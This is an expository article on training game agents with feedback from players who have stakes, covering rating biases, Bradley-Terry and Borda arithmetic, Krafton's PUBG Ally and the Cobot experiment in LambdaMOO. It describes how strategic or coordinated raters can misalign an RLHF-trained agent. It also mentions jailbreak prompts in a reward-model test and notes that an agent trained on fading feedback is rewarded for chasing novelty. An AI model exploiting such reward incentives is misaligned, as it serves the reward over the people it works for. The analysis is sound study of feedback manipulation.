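# Learning from the ratings of game players who have their own stakes in the outcome

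## How players' ratings are used to train an agent

A persistent online world, such as a large online role-playing game, is a shared virtual place that keeps its characters and their histories when any one player logs off. The oldest such worlds consist entirely of text, and people type what their characters say and do. Players own property, hold ranks, belong to guilds and remember how others have treated them. They also interact with software agents, which a developer can train on the rewards, votes, star scores and complaints of the players who meet them. Unlike most people who give feedback to AI systems, these players gain or lose something depending on what the agent learns. For example, some players get richer if they teach a merchant agent to haggle less hard.

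The merchant is a non-player character (NPC), a character the game controls, like a guard or a quest-giver. Other agents fill roles that a human player could have. An AI teammate fights or explores alongside a player, and an AI opponent replaces a human rival. AI moderators are less visible. They look for cheating or abuse, and people can lose their accounts when they make errors. Krafton, the South Korean maker of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, uses an AI model to find cheats in play data and sanctions up to 36,000 accounts a week, according to 곽 (2026), *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, on the Korean news site iNews24.

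### From the button to the changed agent

For example, a town guard might catch a player trespassing. In one version the guard gives a warning, and in another he attacks at once. A player sees both versions and presses a button to choose the better one. Developers learn very little from a single choice, so they collect thousands and use this dataset to train a second model, called a reward model. The reward model takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a number predicting how people would rate it.

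The guard then tries many responses, usually in simulation. The reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score is the reward signal. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard part of training chatbots. Finally, the developers put the retrained guard back into the town. Every player now has to deal with him, including those who never voted and those who voted the other way, and their reactions become data for the next round.

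Some designs leave out the reward model and pass each reward or punishment straight to the learning algorithm, as the makers of Cobot, an early agent in a text world, did. Where players compare behaviours, the usual way to turn their choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two behaviours. The formula gives a probability of one half when they are equal, and the probability approaches one as r_A rises further above r_B. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

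Suppose 100 players compare the two guards and 73 prefer the warning, behaviour A. The best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99, and training will push the guard towards warnings. Then 50 more accounts, all from a guild that loots the bodies of newcomers, vote for the guard who attacks at once. The warning now has 73 votes out of 150, the difference falls to about −0.05, and training pushes the guard weakly towards violence. This happens because the formula treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying quality and has no term for why somebody voted.

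### What players supply, and how they differ from paid annotators

The vote on the guard is an explicit rating, a judgement that the player gives deliberately. Thumbs, stars, rewards and punishments are also explicit ratings. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers treat as a judgement although the player did not intend it as one, such as playing on, leaving, or choosing the same companion again the next day. It takes no effort to collect and nearly everyone supplies it, but a player who leaves may be bored with the agent or may have had to stop for dinner.

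A report is also a deliberate judgement, but usually of another player. Reports can be used as examples of abuse to train a moderator, but the person who files one has often just lost to the person accused. Some games have therefore had juries of players review the record of reported cases and vote to punish or acquit. Jurors who were not in the match have no grudge from it, though they may still share the community's general likes and dislikes.

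Most RLHF practice developed around paid annotators. The company that hires them decides what they compare, gives the same item to several people, includes items with known answers, and stops employing annotators who get too many of those wrong. Little of this is possible with players, who are not hired and choose for themselves what to rate. They may well rate something when it has delighted or enraged them. They know one another, so they can agree on a vote or trade one for a favour. The result also affects them, because they will meet the agent again in the game.

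Living with the result gives players some advantages as raters. Someone who passes the guard every evening knows more about what makes a good guard than an annotator with two short clips, and has more reason to care about the answer. But the same interest can also give that player a reason to answer falsely.

These differences lead to four distortions in the ratings. Griefing is acting in a game to spoil it for others. A griefer gives an agent high ratings for doing damage, such as when a healer lets the wounded die. Brigading is many accounts rating the same target together, either by agreement or because someone has called on them to. It can make a small group look like the majority. In-game incentives are the goods, points or rank that a player can earn by rating, or through what the agent does afterwards. They bias ratings towards whatever benefits the rater, even when the rater means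 no harm. Fandom is a community attached to a character, creator, game or model, whose members rate partly out of loyalty. A fan may rate a favourite's worst performance far above a rival's best.

### Why developers want the data anyway

A live game can produce far more matches between people and agents than a laboratory can. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an AI opponent for Honor of Kings, a mobile game of team battles, played 642,047 matches during the five days in May 2020 when it was open to the game's top-ranked players. Earlier public tests of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had 90 and 7,257 matches, respectively. Although these were matches rather than ratings, they show how many ratings a popular game could collect if it asked its players. To attract participants, the developers offered an honorary title and game rewards to anyone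 who beat the AI, so even these players had a stake in the outcome.

Asking a chosen panel is slower and yields less data. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes an AI companion that takes spoken-style commands in the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. Its user study had 24 players, chosen because they played often and already knew the companion. They compared it with a random human teammate, a teammate controlled through a menu wheel, and playing alone. They found the companion and the random human most enjoyable, and the companion did especially well at carrying out commands. Two dozen experienced users can provide a rough comparison, but they cannot show how beginners would respond to the companion or cover the unusual situations that arise in a game with many players.

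Simulation takes even fewer resources, but it can mislead. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) examined AI agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The agents' scores with one another only weakly predicted their scores with people, and some agents that did better than their rivals in AI-only games did worse than them with human partners. Players' ratings could differ from AI-only results even more than their scores did, since people also care whether a partner is pleasant to play with.

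### What game companies deploy in 2026

More is public about Krafton's PUBG Ally, an AI teammate, than about any other current agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that it ran as a public beta in one of PUBG's side modes from 17 June to 1 July 2026. A player's account and record carry over between matches, but each match starts afresh, so PUBG is not a persistent world in the full sense. What its makers have learned about ratings therefore applies to persistent worlds only by analogy.

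A player talks to Ally through a microphone while the two of them search for weapons and fight. In an interview with NVIDIA, whose software runs part of the system, two Krafton developers explained how Ally works. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text. A small language model uses that text and a plain-text description of the match to choose what Ally says and does. Aiming and dodging require faster reactions than a language model can provide, so a set of prepared rules handles them. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* noted that the opponents in this mode were other pairs of one human and one AI. Any change to Ally would therefore have affected both a player's partner and the AIs on opposing teams.

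Before Ally's beta, Krafton rented whole internet cafes and recruited more than 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches with successive versions of the agent, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Luo and colleagues report that the company trained the agent in repeated rounds on records from nearly 39,000 sessions with real players.

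Krafton also used testers' opinions to revise its measure of a good teammate. The team had begun with its own metric, a weighted sum of measurements of Ally's dialogue and actions, but testers ranked the versions in a significantly different order from the one the company had predicted. Krafton then released several versions with each update and kept adjusting the weights to match what the testers cared about, Inven Global reported. This is close to fitting a reward model, except that the developers adjusted the weights by judgement instead of calculating them with the Bradley-Terry model. The developers told NVIDIA that surveys, written comments and A/B tests, in which different players get different versions, also guided the tuning.

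Krafton does not describe turning the players' verdicts into a reward signal in either account, though. It used the matches as examples of play and the players' opinions to choose and tune versions. Krafton also recruited the testers and set the terms, which makes them more like hired annotators than players on an open server.

Once Ally was available to the public, the company said that Ally did not learn or evolve by itself in real time, and it required users to accept a notice before playing. Ally does have a memory, which is easy to confuse with learning. When one tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, Ally stored a note about that player and found one unprompted from the next match onward. Training on ratings would change the model itself, so it would also change the teammate that other players get.

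Krafton also asked players to rate the beta. Among survey respondents whose play it could confirm in game records, those who would recommend Ally outnumbered those who would not by 25.1 percentage points, Luo and colleagues report. Checking the records excludes people who never used Ally, but it doesn't correct for the ratings of devoted PUBG fans or of players who liked Ally because it won them matches. At the end of July, Krafton's chief executive said that an upgraded version was in development based on users' reactions and feedback, and that the company was still considering whether to make Ally a product, according to *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"* (문, 2026). The feedback therefore reaches the agent through employees who read it and decide what to do.

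The head of Krafton's game AI research told reporters in July that players dislike bots that are too good, 곽 wrote, and that the aim was a humanlike partner people would want to team up with. Whoever trains an agent on players' ratings has to interpret them, because a low rating for a very strong bot could reflect either a reasonable taste in games or irritation at having lost to it, and the score would be the same.

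Other companies have done less with players' ratings, or have published less about it. In a closed playtest, a few hundred people tried Ubisoft's Teammates, squad members that respond to a player's voice. Fortnite let squads recruit Darth Vader and talk to him, with one of Google's Gemini models generating his replies. AI Dungeon continues a story from whatever the player types. Luo and colleagues cover all three but don't describe any of them as learning from players' ratings.

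No public evidence shows that any commercial agent in a multiplayer game learns from players' ratings while in service. A company may be doing this without announcing it, since studios seldom publish their training methods. The direct evidence comes from a few research projects, chiefly Cobot and the text game LIGHT. All other evidence has to be drawn from game moderation, recommender systems and the training of language models, where people with a stake already rate things in large numbers.

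## When a rater's stake makes a rating misleading

Nearly everyone who meets an agent in a persistent world has some interest in how it behaves. Having an interest is different from giving a false rating because of it, so a definition of a stake has to keep the two apart. When player i gives a rating r, the player's payoff has two parts:

payoff_i(r) = g_i(r) + V_i(the agent trained on r and on everyone else's ratings)

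g_i is what the player gets from the act of rating itself, such as a reward token or a guild leader's approval. V_i is the value of the resulting agent to the player. The player has a stake if the payoff changes with r. The stake makes the rating misleading when the r with the highest payoff differs from the player's honest answer to the question on the screen.

Suppose a shopkeeper agent can either check what goods are worth before buying them (behaviour A) or pay whatever the seller asks (behaviour B). A miner with a cartload of ore gets rich from B. The miner can honestly vote for B if the developers ask "Which shopkeeper do you prefer?", but the same vote is probably a lie if they ask which one is better for the town.

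Raters with a stake respond to it in different ways. An honest but partial rater gives a sincere opinion that happens to suit them, like a miner who believes that generous shopkeepers make a livelier town. A strategic rater gives whichever rating will move the agent the way they want, whether or not it matches their opinion. A malicious rater wants the agent to get worse and enjoys other people's losses. A coordinated rater follows a group's plan, as in a review bomb, and may also be sincere, strategic or malicious.

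*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists inattentive and ideologically motivated people among those who label data for RLHF. Ideologically motivated raters have a stake in V_i, because an agent that shares their views is worth more to them. Inattentive raters gain nothing from any particular mistake, so their errors count as noise.

### Noise averages out and a shared interest does not

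A player's rating of a behaviour b then breaks down as follows:

rating_i(b) = quality(b) + interest_i(b) + noise_i(b)

Quality is what the developers want to learn, and it is the same whoever does the rating. Interest is how much the player's stake moves the rating. Noise is every accidental effect on the rating, such as a slip of the thumb or a bad mood.

Suppose players rate a behaviour in stars, and each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of one star. The noise in the average of n ratings then has a standard deviation of 1/√n stars, which is 0.1 for 100 players and 0.01 for 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of the players profit from the behaviour and add two stars each. The average is 0.2 stars too high, whether there are 100 players or 10,000. Opposing interests can cancel, for example if buyers lose what sellers gain and both groups rate equally often, but an interest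 that many raters share and few oppose will bias the average.

Votes work in a similar way. Suppose 200 ordinary players compare the two shopkeepers. Of these, 120 prefer A because overpaying for ore pushes up everyone's prices, and 80 prefer B because a sale takes less time. A mining guild then casts 60 votes for B. The last column of the table gives the fitted Bradley-Terry difference, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of A's votes divided by B's.

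| Who votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary players | 120 | 80 | +0.41 |
| The same 200 and a guild of 60 | 120 | 140 | −0.15 |
| 2,000 ordinary players and a guild of 60 | 1,200 | 860 | +0.33 |
| 2,000 ordinary players and a guild of 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 | −0.15 |
| 200 ordinary players, a fifth of whom press the wrong button | 112 | 88 | +0.24 |

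As in the vote on the town guard, the guild turns a clear win into a narrow loss. If the guild stays at 60, having ten times as many ordinary players corrects the result. But a guild can recruit from the same growing population, and if it also grows tenfold, the result is as bad as before because its share of the votes hasn't changed.

Mistakes have a milder effect. If every ordinary player has a one-in-five chance of pressing the wrong button, then on average 24 of A's supporters and 16 of B's will do so, which cuts A's lead from 40 votes to 24. With 200 voters, chance would erase that lead about 2% of the time, and with 2,000 it would almost never happen. But the fitted difference settles at +0.24 instead of +0.41 however many people vote, and the guild needs only 25 votes to overturn A's lead instead of 41.

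Developers can't work out the interest from the ratings alone, because adding 0.2 to the quality and subtracting 0.2 from everyone's interest leaves every rating the same. To separate the two, they need other information, such as trading records that show who sells ore.

### What the fitted reward averages over

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's rating but that the reward model doesn't receive as an input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool the answers anonymously. So are the day of the week and the way a rater understood the instructions. For the shopkeeper, guild membership is hidden context.

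They proved two results about what happens when developers fit the usual reward model anyway. The reassuring one concerns utility, which is how much a behaviour is worth to a person. If people's deviations from the average utility are pure noise, meaning they are independent and have the same distribution for every behaviour, then under a mild technical condition the fitted rewards rank the behaviours by average utility. The same-distribution assumption fails for the guild, which has a stake in B but not in A.

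The other result covers hidden context in general. With unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards rank behaviours by their Borda count, which is also the basis of a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of a behaviour a is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/m) × Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here m is the number of behaviours, and the sum runs over all of them. Only wins count, so the strength of a person's preference matters only when it changes which behaviour wins. Siththaranjan and his co-authors give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10. The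 average effect is a gain of 1.2. But 80% of users prefer answers that leave the grants out, so the fitted difference is ln(20/80), or about −1.39, and the chatbot learns not to mention them.

This usefully keeps a miner who stands to make a fortune from having more votes than one who stands to make a few coins, but it also means that a newcomer whom an agent drives out of the game counts for no more than a veteran who finds the agent slightly amusing. Collecting more comparisons won't necessarily help, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average utility, even with unlimited data.

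They also showed the effect in real training data. In one public dataset of chatbot conversations, raters had judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context is at work. These raters differed in their instructions, not their interests, so the evidence applies to players only by analogy. A wide spread would also look much the same whether a guild or an honest minority had caused it.

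### Why some raters gain by lying

Under the Borda rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Switching to another rule doesn't remove the problem in general, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either a single voter decides the result whatever the others want, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. A rule under which no one ever gains by misreporting is called strategyproof.

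In a three-option version of the town guard example, the guard can attack, fine or warn a trespasser. Three players each compare all three pairs, and the response with the most wins becomes the guard's behaviour. The developers break ties alphabetically. Two players, Ana and Ben, like fines best, then attacks, then warnings. Caro likes attacks best, then warnings, then fines. If everyone is honest, Attack and Fine win four comparisons each and Warn wins one, so the guard attacks. Now Ana claims to prefer warnings to attacks. Attack falls to three wins, Warn rises to two and Fine still has four, so the guard issues fines. Ana's lie would be hard to spot because it was only about a pair that didn't include her favourite.

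The theorem doesn't cover a choice between only two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof because voting against your own preference can't help you. The mining guild faces such a choice. Its members prefer the shopkeeper who overpays, so they have no need to lie, and a strategyproof rule would still count all 60 of their votes. Such rules can deter raters from lying, but they don't correct for the partiality of honest raters.

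RLHF produces a set of numerical rewards instead of a single winner, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof either, and that one strategic rater can substantially misalign the trained agent.

None of this shows how often people lie. In a game with 10,000 voters, a single vote rarely decides anything, so a selfish player might not bother to lie. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary people behave this way.

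### Whether ordinary users change their behaviour

The evidence here comes from studies of music listening, social media and bargaining games, not from players rating an agent in a persistent world. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player that let people like, dislike and skip songs. They recruited 750 participants and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The music player chose songs at random throughout, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

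The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the others that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no information.

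Participants in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped about three more songs within the first five seconds. The listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group without information, although its instructions didn't mention the like and dislike buttons. Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain this last difference.

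These counts show how often participants pressed a button, but not whether they pressed it falsely. In a survey after the experiment, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others said they ignored songs they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on real platforms, and 28% said they did not. These percentages are rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

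Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), and nearly 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode that the algorithm ignored. The researchers also built a mathematical model in which the platform's goals match its users' goals. Even in this model, people with minority tastes sometimes avoid popular videos they would enjoy, because they fear the platform will misclassify them as mainstream users. Similarly, a player who likes an occasional joke from a companion agent might give every joke a low rating, for fear of getting nothing but jokes.

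Most of these people were adjusting their own feeds, whereas an agent trained on pooled ratings changes for everyone. Of the 100 users of recommendation platforms in Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata's survey (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2025), 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to change what other people would see.

People may also alter their behaviour when they have nothing to gain. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. In one experiment, the researchers told 127 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face later, told 107 that the AI would face only other people, and told another 101 nothing about training. Both training groups gave up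 money by rejecting low offers ($3 or less) more often than the third group did. The researchers found no significant difference between participants who would face the AI and those who were training it only for others.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that the habit persisted when people played again and knew that they were no longer training anything. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reported a further study, in which fairness conflicted with profit. Some participants were training an AI to respond to offers that they would later make themselves, so accepting a low offer would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them in future. They tended to reject the low offers anyway.

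That is hard to reconcile with a rater who calculates the most profitable answer. But only cents were at stake in the 2023 experiments, and a player with a year's worth of ore to sell might calculate more carefully. Kool also cautioned, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that participants may not have been thinking about the future and may just have followed a natural dislike of unfair offers.

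### When an interest is what the agent should learn

Alignment is meant to serve people's interests, so a developer who removed every interest from the ratings would have little left to align the agent with. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure the value of an AI system that affects several people as a weighted sum of what each person gains or loses. If quality means this sum, it consists of people's interests, including the rater's. A rating distorts the result when it pushes it away from the sum, for instance because someone exaggerates a gain or because the people who lose have no vote.

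Someone who plays a healer might give an AI healing companion a low rating because it is too weak. That player would benefit from a stronger companion, but so would the rest of the party, who would survive more often. The complaint also describes a real fault, so developers should learn from it. They would need to be more careful if the companion also fought in tournaments, where a stronger companion helps its own side and disadvantages opponents who may never have rated it.

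A merchant who wants a gullible shopkeeper is in a different position, because the merchant gains at other players' expense. Suppose behaviour B earns each of the 60 guild members 5 coins a day, is worth 1 coin a day to each of the 80 ordinary players who like quick sales, and costs each of the other 120 players 4 coins a day. B wins the vote by 140 to 120, but it does more harm than good, because the gains come to 380 coins a day and the losses to 480. The guild members may have answered honestly, and the error comes from counting votes equally when players gain or lose different amounts.

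If each member earned 10 coins instead, the gains would be 680 and the sum would favour B. A developer who still wanted to protect the 120 would need another principle, such as a limit on how much any one player may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the sum under such limits. A developer also has to decide on moral grounds, since calculation can't settle it, whether to count every gain, including a malicious player's pleasure in other people's losses.

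Someone who reports a harasser may have the strongest stake of all, since they want that person gone, but they are also likely to be the best witness. Because their report is a claim about events, moderators can often check it against a chat log and distinguish it from a sore loser's false accusation. They can't check whether a player truly finds a shopkeeper pleasant, because no log records that.

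### The case for discarding staked ratings

A developer might still prefer to throw out all ratings from people with a stake and train the agent on the rest. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The reward signal should measure the quality of the agent's behaviour.
2. A stake gives a rater a reason to report something other than quality.
3. Enough raters act on that reason, and in the same direction, to bias the result.
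4. Developers can tell which ratings come from people with a stake.
5. The remaining ratings are plentiful enough to train on, and more accurate.

The first premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A shopkeeper's quality includes what it does for the people who sell to it. If the developers delete all the miners' ratings, they also lose complaints about rude service and broken menus.

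A stake can also give players a reason to rate honestly, because they have to live with the agent they rate. The second premise holds only when the answer that benefits a player differs from the honest one, as it does when the developers ask a miner what is good for the town.

The third premise depends on the setting. In the music and TikTok studies, many people adapted their behaviour, but often to help the algorithm understand them, and their changes influenced it in many different directions. Even organised, insincere ratings can do good. Fedorova and her co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, mainstream users can improve a neglected minority's recommendations by deliberately overrating a niche item, without making anyone else's worse. They also ran a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles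 and authors to their records. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, these simulated readers followed a plan designed to help others, which a mining guild has no reason to do.

Game companies can satisfy the fourth premise more easily than most, because their records show who belongs to which guild and who trades with whom. But they can't see friendships outside the game or private sales of in-game gold for real money. If they delete only the ratings from players whose stakes they can see, players with hidden stakes will account for a larger share of the ratings that remain.

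The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. In a persistent world, the people with no stake in an agent are mostly those who never meet it, so they would have to judge it from short clips, as hired annotators do. Removing the personal stake may not remove the distortion either, since the participants who trained an AI for strangers behaved much like those who trained it for themselves.

A narrower rule avoids these objections. Developers have good reason to discount a rating when the rater gains at other players' expense and no record can confirm the rater's report, especially when many raters share the same gain. Under this rule, developers would discount the mining guild's ratings but not the healer's, and they would send the harassment report to someone who can read the chat log.

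## Who rates, how often, and when they stop

The damage that a group with a stake can do depends on how many other players rate. In the shopkeeper example, the mining guild needed 41 votes to overturn the choice of 200 ordinary players. If only a tenth of those players had voted, splitting 12 to 8, the guild would have needed 5.

The most direct evidence on who rates, how often, and when they stop comes from Cobot, an agent that learned from the rewards and punishments given by residents of the text world LambdaMOO in 2000. Ratings were scarce there, and later figures show a similar shortage for chatbots, though chatbot users don't share a world with one another.

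### An agent that any resident could train

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. The world is laid out as a mansion, and its residents build the rooms and objects. Many residents had known one another for years. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people.

At first Cobot only responded to others. It counted who did what to whom, answered questions about these statistics and made simple conversation. On 10 May 2000 its makers also let it act unprompted and learn from the results. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes the five months of training that followed.

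Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It could start a topic in four ways, by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the Boston Globe.
- It could start a roll call, a local word game in which someone calls out a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation, and these counted as two actions.
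- It could comment on the mood of the room, for example by remarking that it was quiet.
- It could introduce two people whom it had never seen interact.

Any resident could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Its makers also counted friendly gestures like hugs as weaker rewards, and gestures like spanks as weaker punishments, because residents already used them to show approval or disapproval. A hug is harder to interpret than a reward command, since the person may only be saying hello.

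The software credited each reward to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. The wrong action could get credit because Cobot also answered people between these actions. For example, if Cobot started a roll call, gave someone a funny reply a minute later and got a hug for the reply, the roll call got the credit. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues treat such mistakes as noise in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006).

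Cobot learned a separate policy for each person, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and acted on a mixture of the policies of the people in the room. Its makers had three reasons. First, people's tastes differed so much that who was present mattered more than anything else about the situation. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 examples a month, and residents would lose interest unless their training had a quick effect. A single policy that considered which of roughly 250 people were present would have taken too long to learn. Third, they expected a few people to do far more training than the rest and didn't want them to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone.

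The mixing method came from *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000). Shelton warned that combining several people's rewards into one number can discard vital information. If one resident gives a roll call +1 and another gives it −1, the sum is zero, the same as if neither cared.

### A few people did most of the training

The makers' expectation was correct. The table gives their counts, with the shares worked out from them.

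| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that Cobot chose | 63,123 | |
| Actions that at least one person rated | 3,171 | 5.0% of actions |
| People who rated at least one action | 254 | |
| People who rated 20 actions or fewer | 218 | 85.8% of raters |
| People who rated 21 to 49 actions | 21 | 8.3% of raters |
| People who rated 50 actions or more | 15 | 5.9% of raters |
| Actions that "User M" rated | 594 | 18.7% of rated actions |

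About one in 19 of LambdaMOO's 4,836 active accounts at the time ever rated Cobot, although many residents may never have met it. The 15 most active raters together gave at least 1,313 ratings: 594 from User M, 69 from another resident called User S, and at least 50 from each of the other 13. That is at least 41% of all the feedback if no two people rated the same action.

What Cobot learned depended heavily on the amount of training. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose one with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for an agent choosing at random. The policy for User S chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 at random. For the vast majority of raters, Cobot's policy stayed close to random. Isbell and colleagues suggest that these people gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that some may not have had one.

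Unlike M, another resident, User O, seemed to dislike repeated roll calls. Cobot's behaviour moved strongly towards M's preferences when M entered the room and became more varied when M left. Separate policies limited M's influence to the times when M was there, though everyone else in the room then heard more roll calls too. A single reward model fitted to everyone's ratings would not have limited M's influence in this way.

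Nothing in either paper suggests that M meant any harm. M cared more about Cobot than other people did, or had more time. A developer who checked these ratings only for sabotage would find nothing wrong, but the ratings would still give a poor picture of what the community wanted.

### Why the reward fell while Cobot was learning

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning system by its average reward, which should rise as the system learns. Cobot's average reward fell. The average amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, so people were giving less feedback overall, not just punishing more.

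Isbell and colleagues give two explanations for why people gave Cobot less feedback over time. One is that people got bored, because LambdaMOO's residents valued novelty and a feature that amused them at first could later annoy them. The other is that once Cobot behaved as people wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time while Cobot was learning to do what they had rewarded.

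An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in its first month, and 60 please a resident while 40 annoy her. She rates a quarter of each kind, giving +1 as a reward and −1 as a punishment. Later, the agent improves, and 80 of its 100 actions please her.

| | Rewards | Punishments | Average per action | Average per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 15 | 10 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
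| Later, if she rates one in 20 of both kinds | 4 | 1 | +0.03 | +0.60 |
| Later, if she rates one in 40 pleasing actions and a quarter of the annoying ones | 2 | 5 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

The average rating per action falls in both later cases, even though the agent has improved. Dividing by the number of ratings instead corrects this if the player now rates good and bad actions less often by the same proportion. But if she has stopped praising the agent and still complains, the average per rating is even more misleading. A developer who used either average to compare the two versions could easily go back to the old, worse one.

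Fading feedback can also distort training. If the algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, a new trick that gets praise will earn more reward than a useful habit that people have stopped commenting on. An agent that maximises total reward would then have an incentive to keep surprising people, even if they would prefer it to be reliable.

Cobot's makers instead measured success by comparing the actions each heavily involved user had rewarded, the actions the policy favoured, and the actions Cobot took when that user was present. For M, the three rankings agreed almost perfectly. This shows that Cobot learned from the ratings, but not that M still enjoyed roll calls in October, since M's silence by then could have meant contentment or boredom.

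### Competing for a place on Cobot's list

Cobot kept a list of its "playmates", the people who interacted with it most, and read out the names on request. Residents began competing to move up the list, which gave some of them another reason to interact with Cobot, unrelated to its behaviour. One resident, Sparklebug, boasted about the hard work it took to overtake HFh, the character of Cobot's co-creator Charles Isbell.

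The list was an older feature that the makers left on during the training, so a hug could both raise a resident's place on it and reward Cobot's latest action. A resident who hugged Cobot only to overtake a rival would have accidentally rewarded that action, such as a roll call or a sports headline. Isbell and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so its effect on the training is unknown.

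The competition also made the Living Room noisier, because people kept asking Cobot questions aloud and its answers filled everyone's screens. Its makers had already limited how often it could act unprompted and made it whisper most answers to the person who asked. They also provided a command that stopped it from speaking aloud for a random length of time. When this wasn't enough, they gave themselves and a chosen group of regulars the ability to make Cobot ignore particular players. All these controls were meant to reduce noise rather than to protect the ratings.

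### Teachers who praise more than they punish

Even people with no rival to beat may not use rewards the way a learning algorithm is designed to interpret them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The participants couldn't control Sophie or tell her what to do, but they could drag the mouse to send a positive or negative signal of any strength, and click on an object to show what the signal was about. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could later do alone. All but one succeeded in teaching her.

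On average, 69.8% of a participant's signals were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of their training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her success doesn't explain it. Some said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suggest that people may have felt bad about punishing her, or may have stopped because punishment had no visible effect.

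Participants also rewarded things that Sophie hadn't done yet. Although the instructions described the signals as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. They probably meant that she should pick it up next, but the algorithm applied the reward to whatever she had just done.

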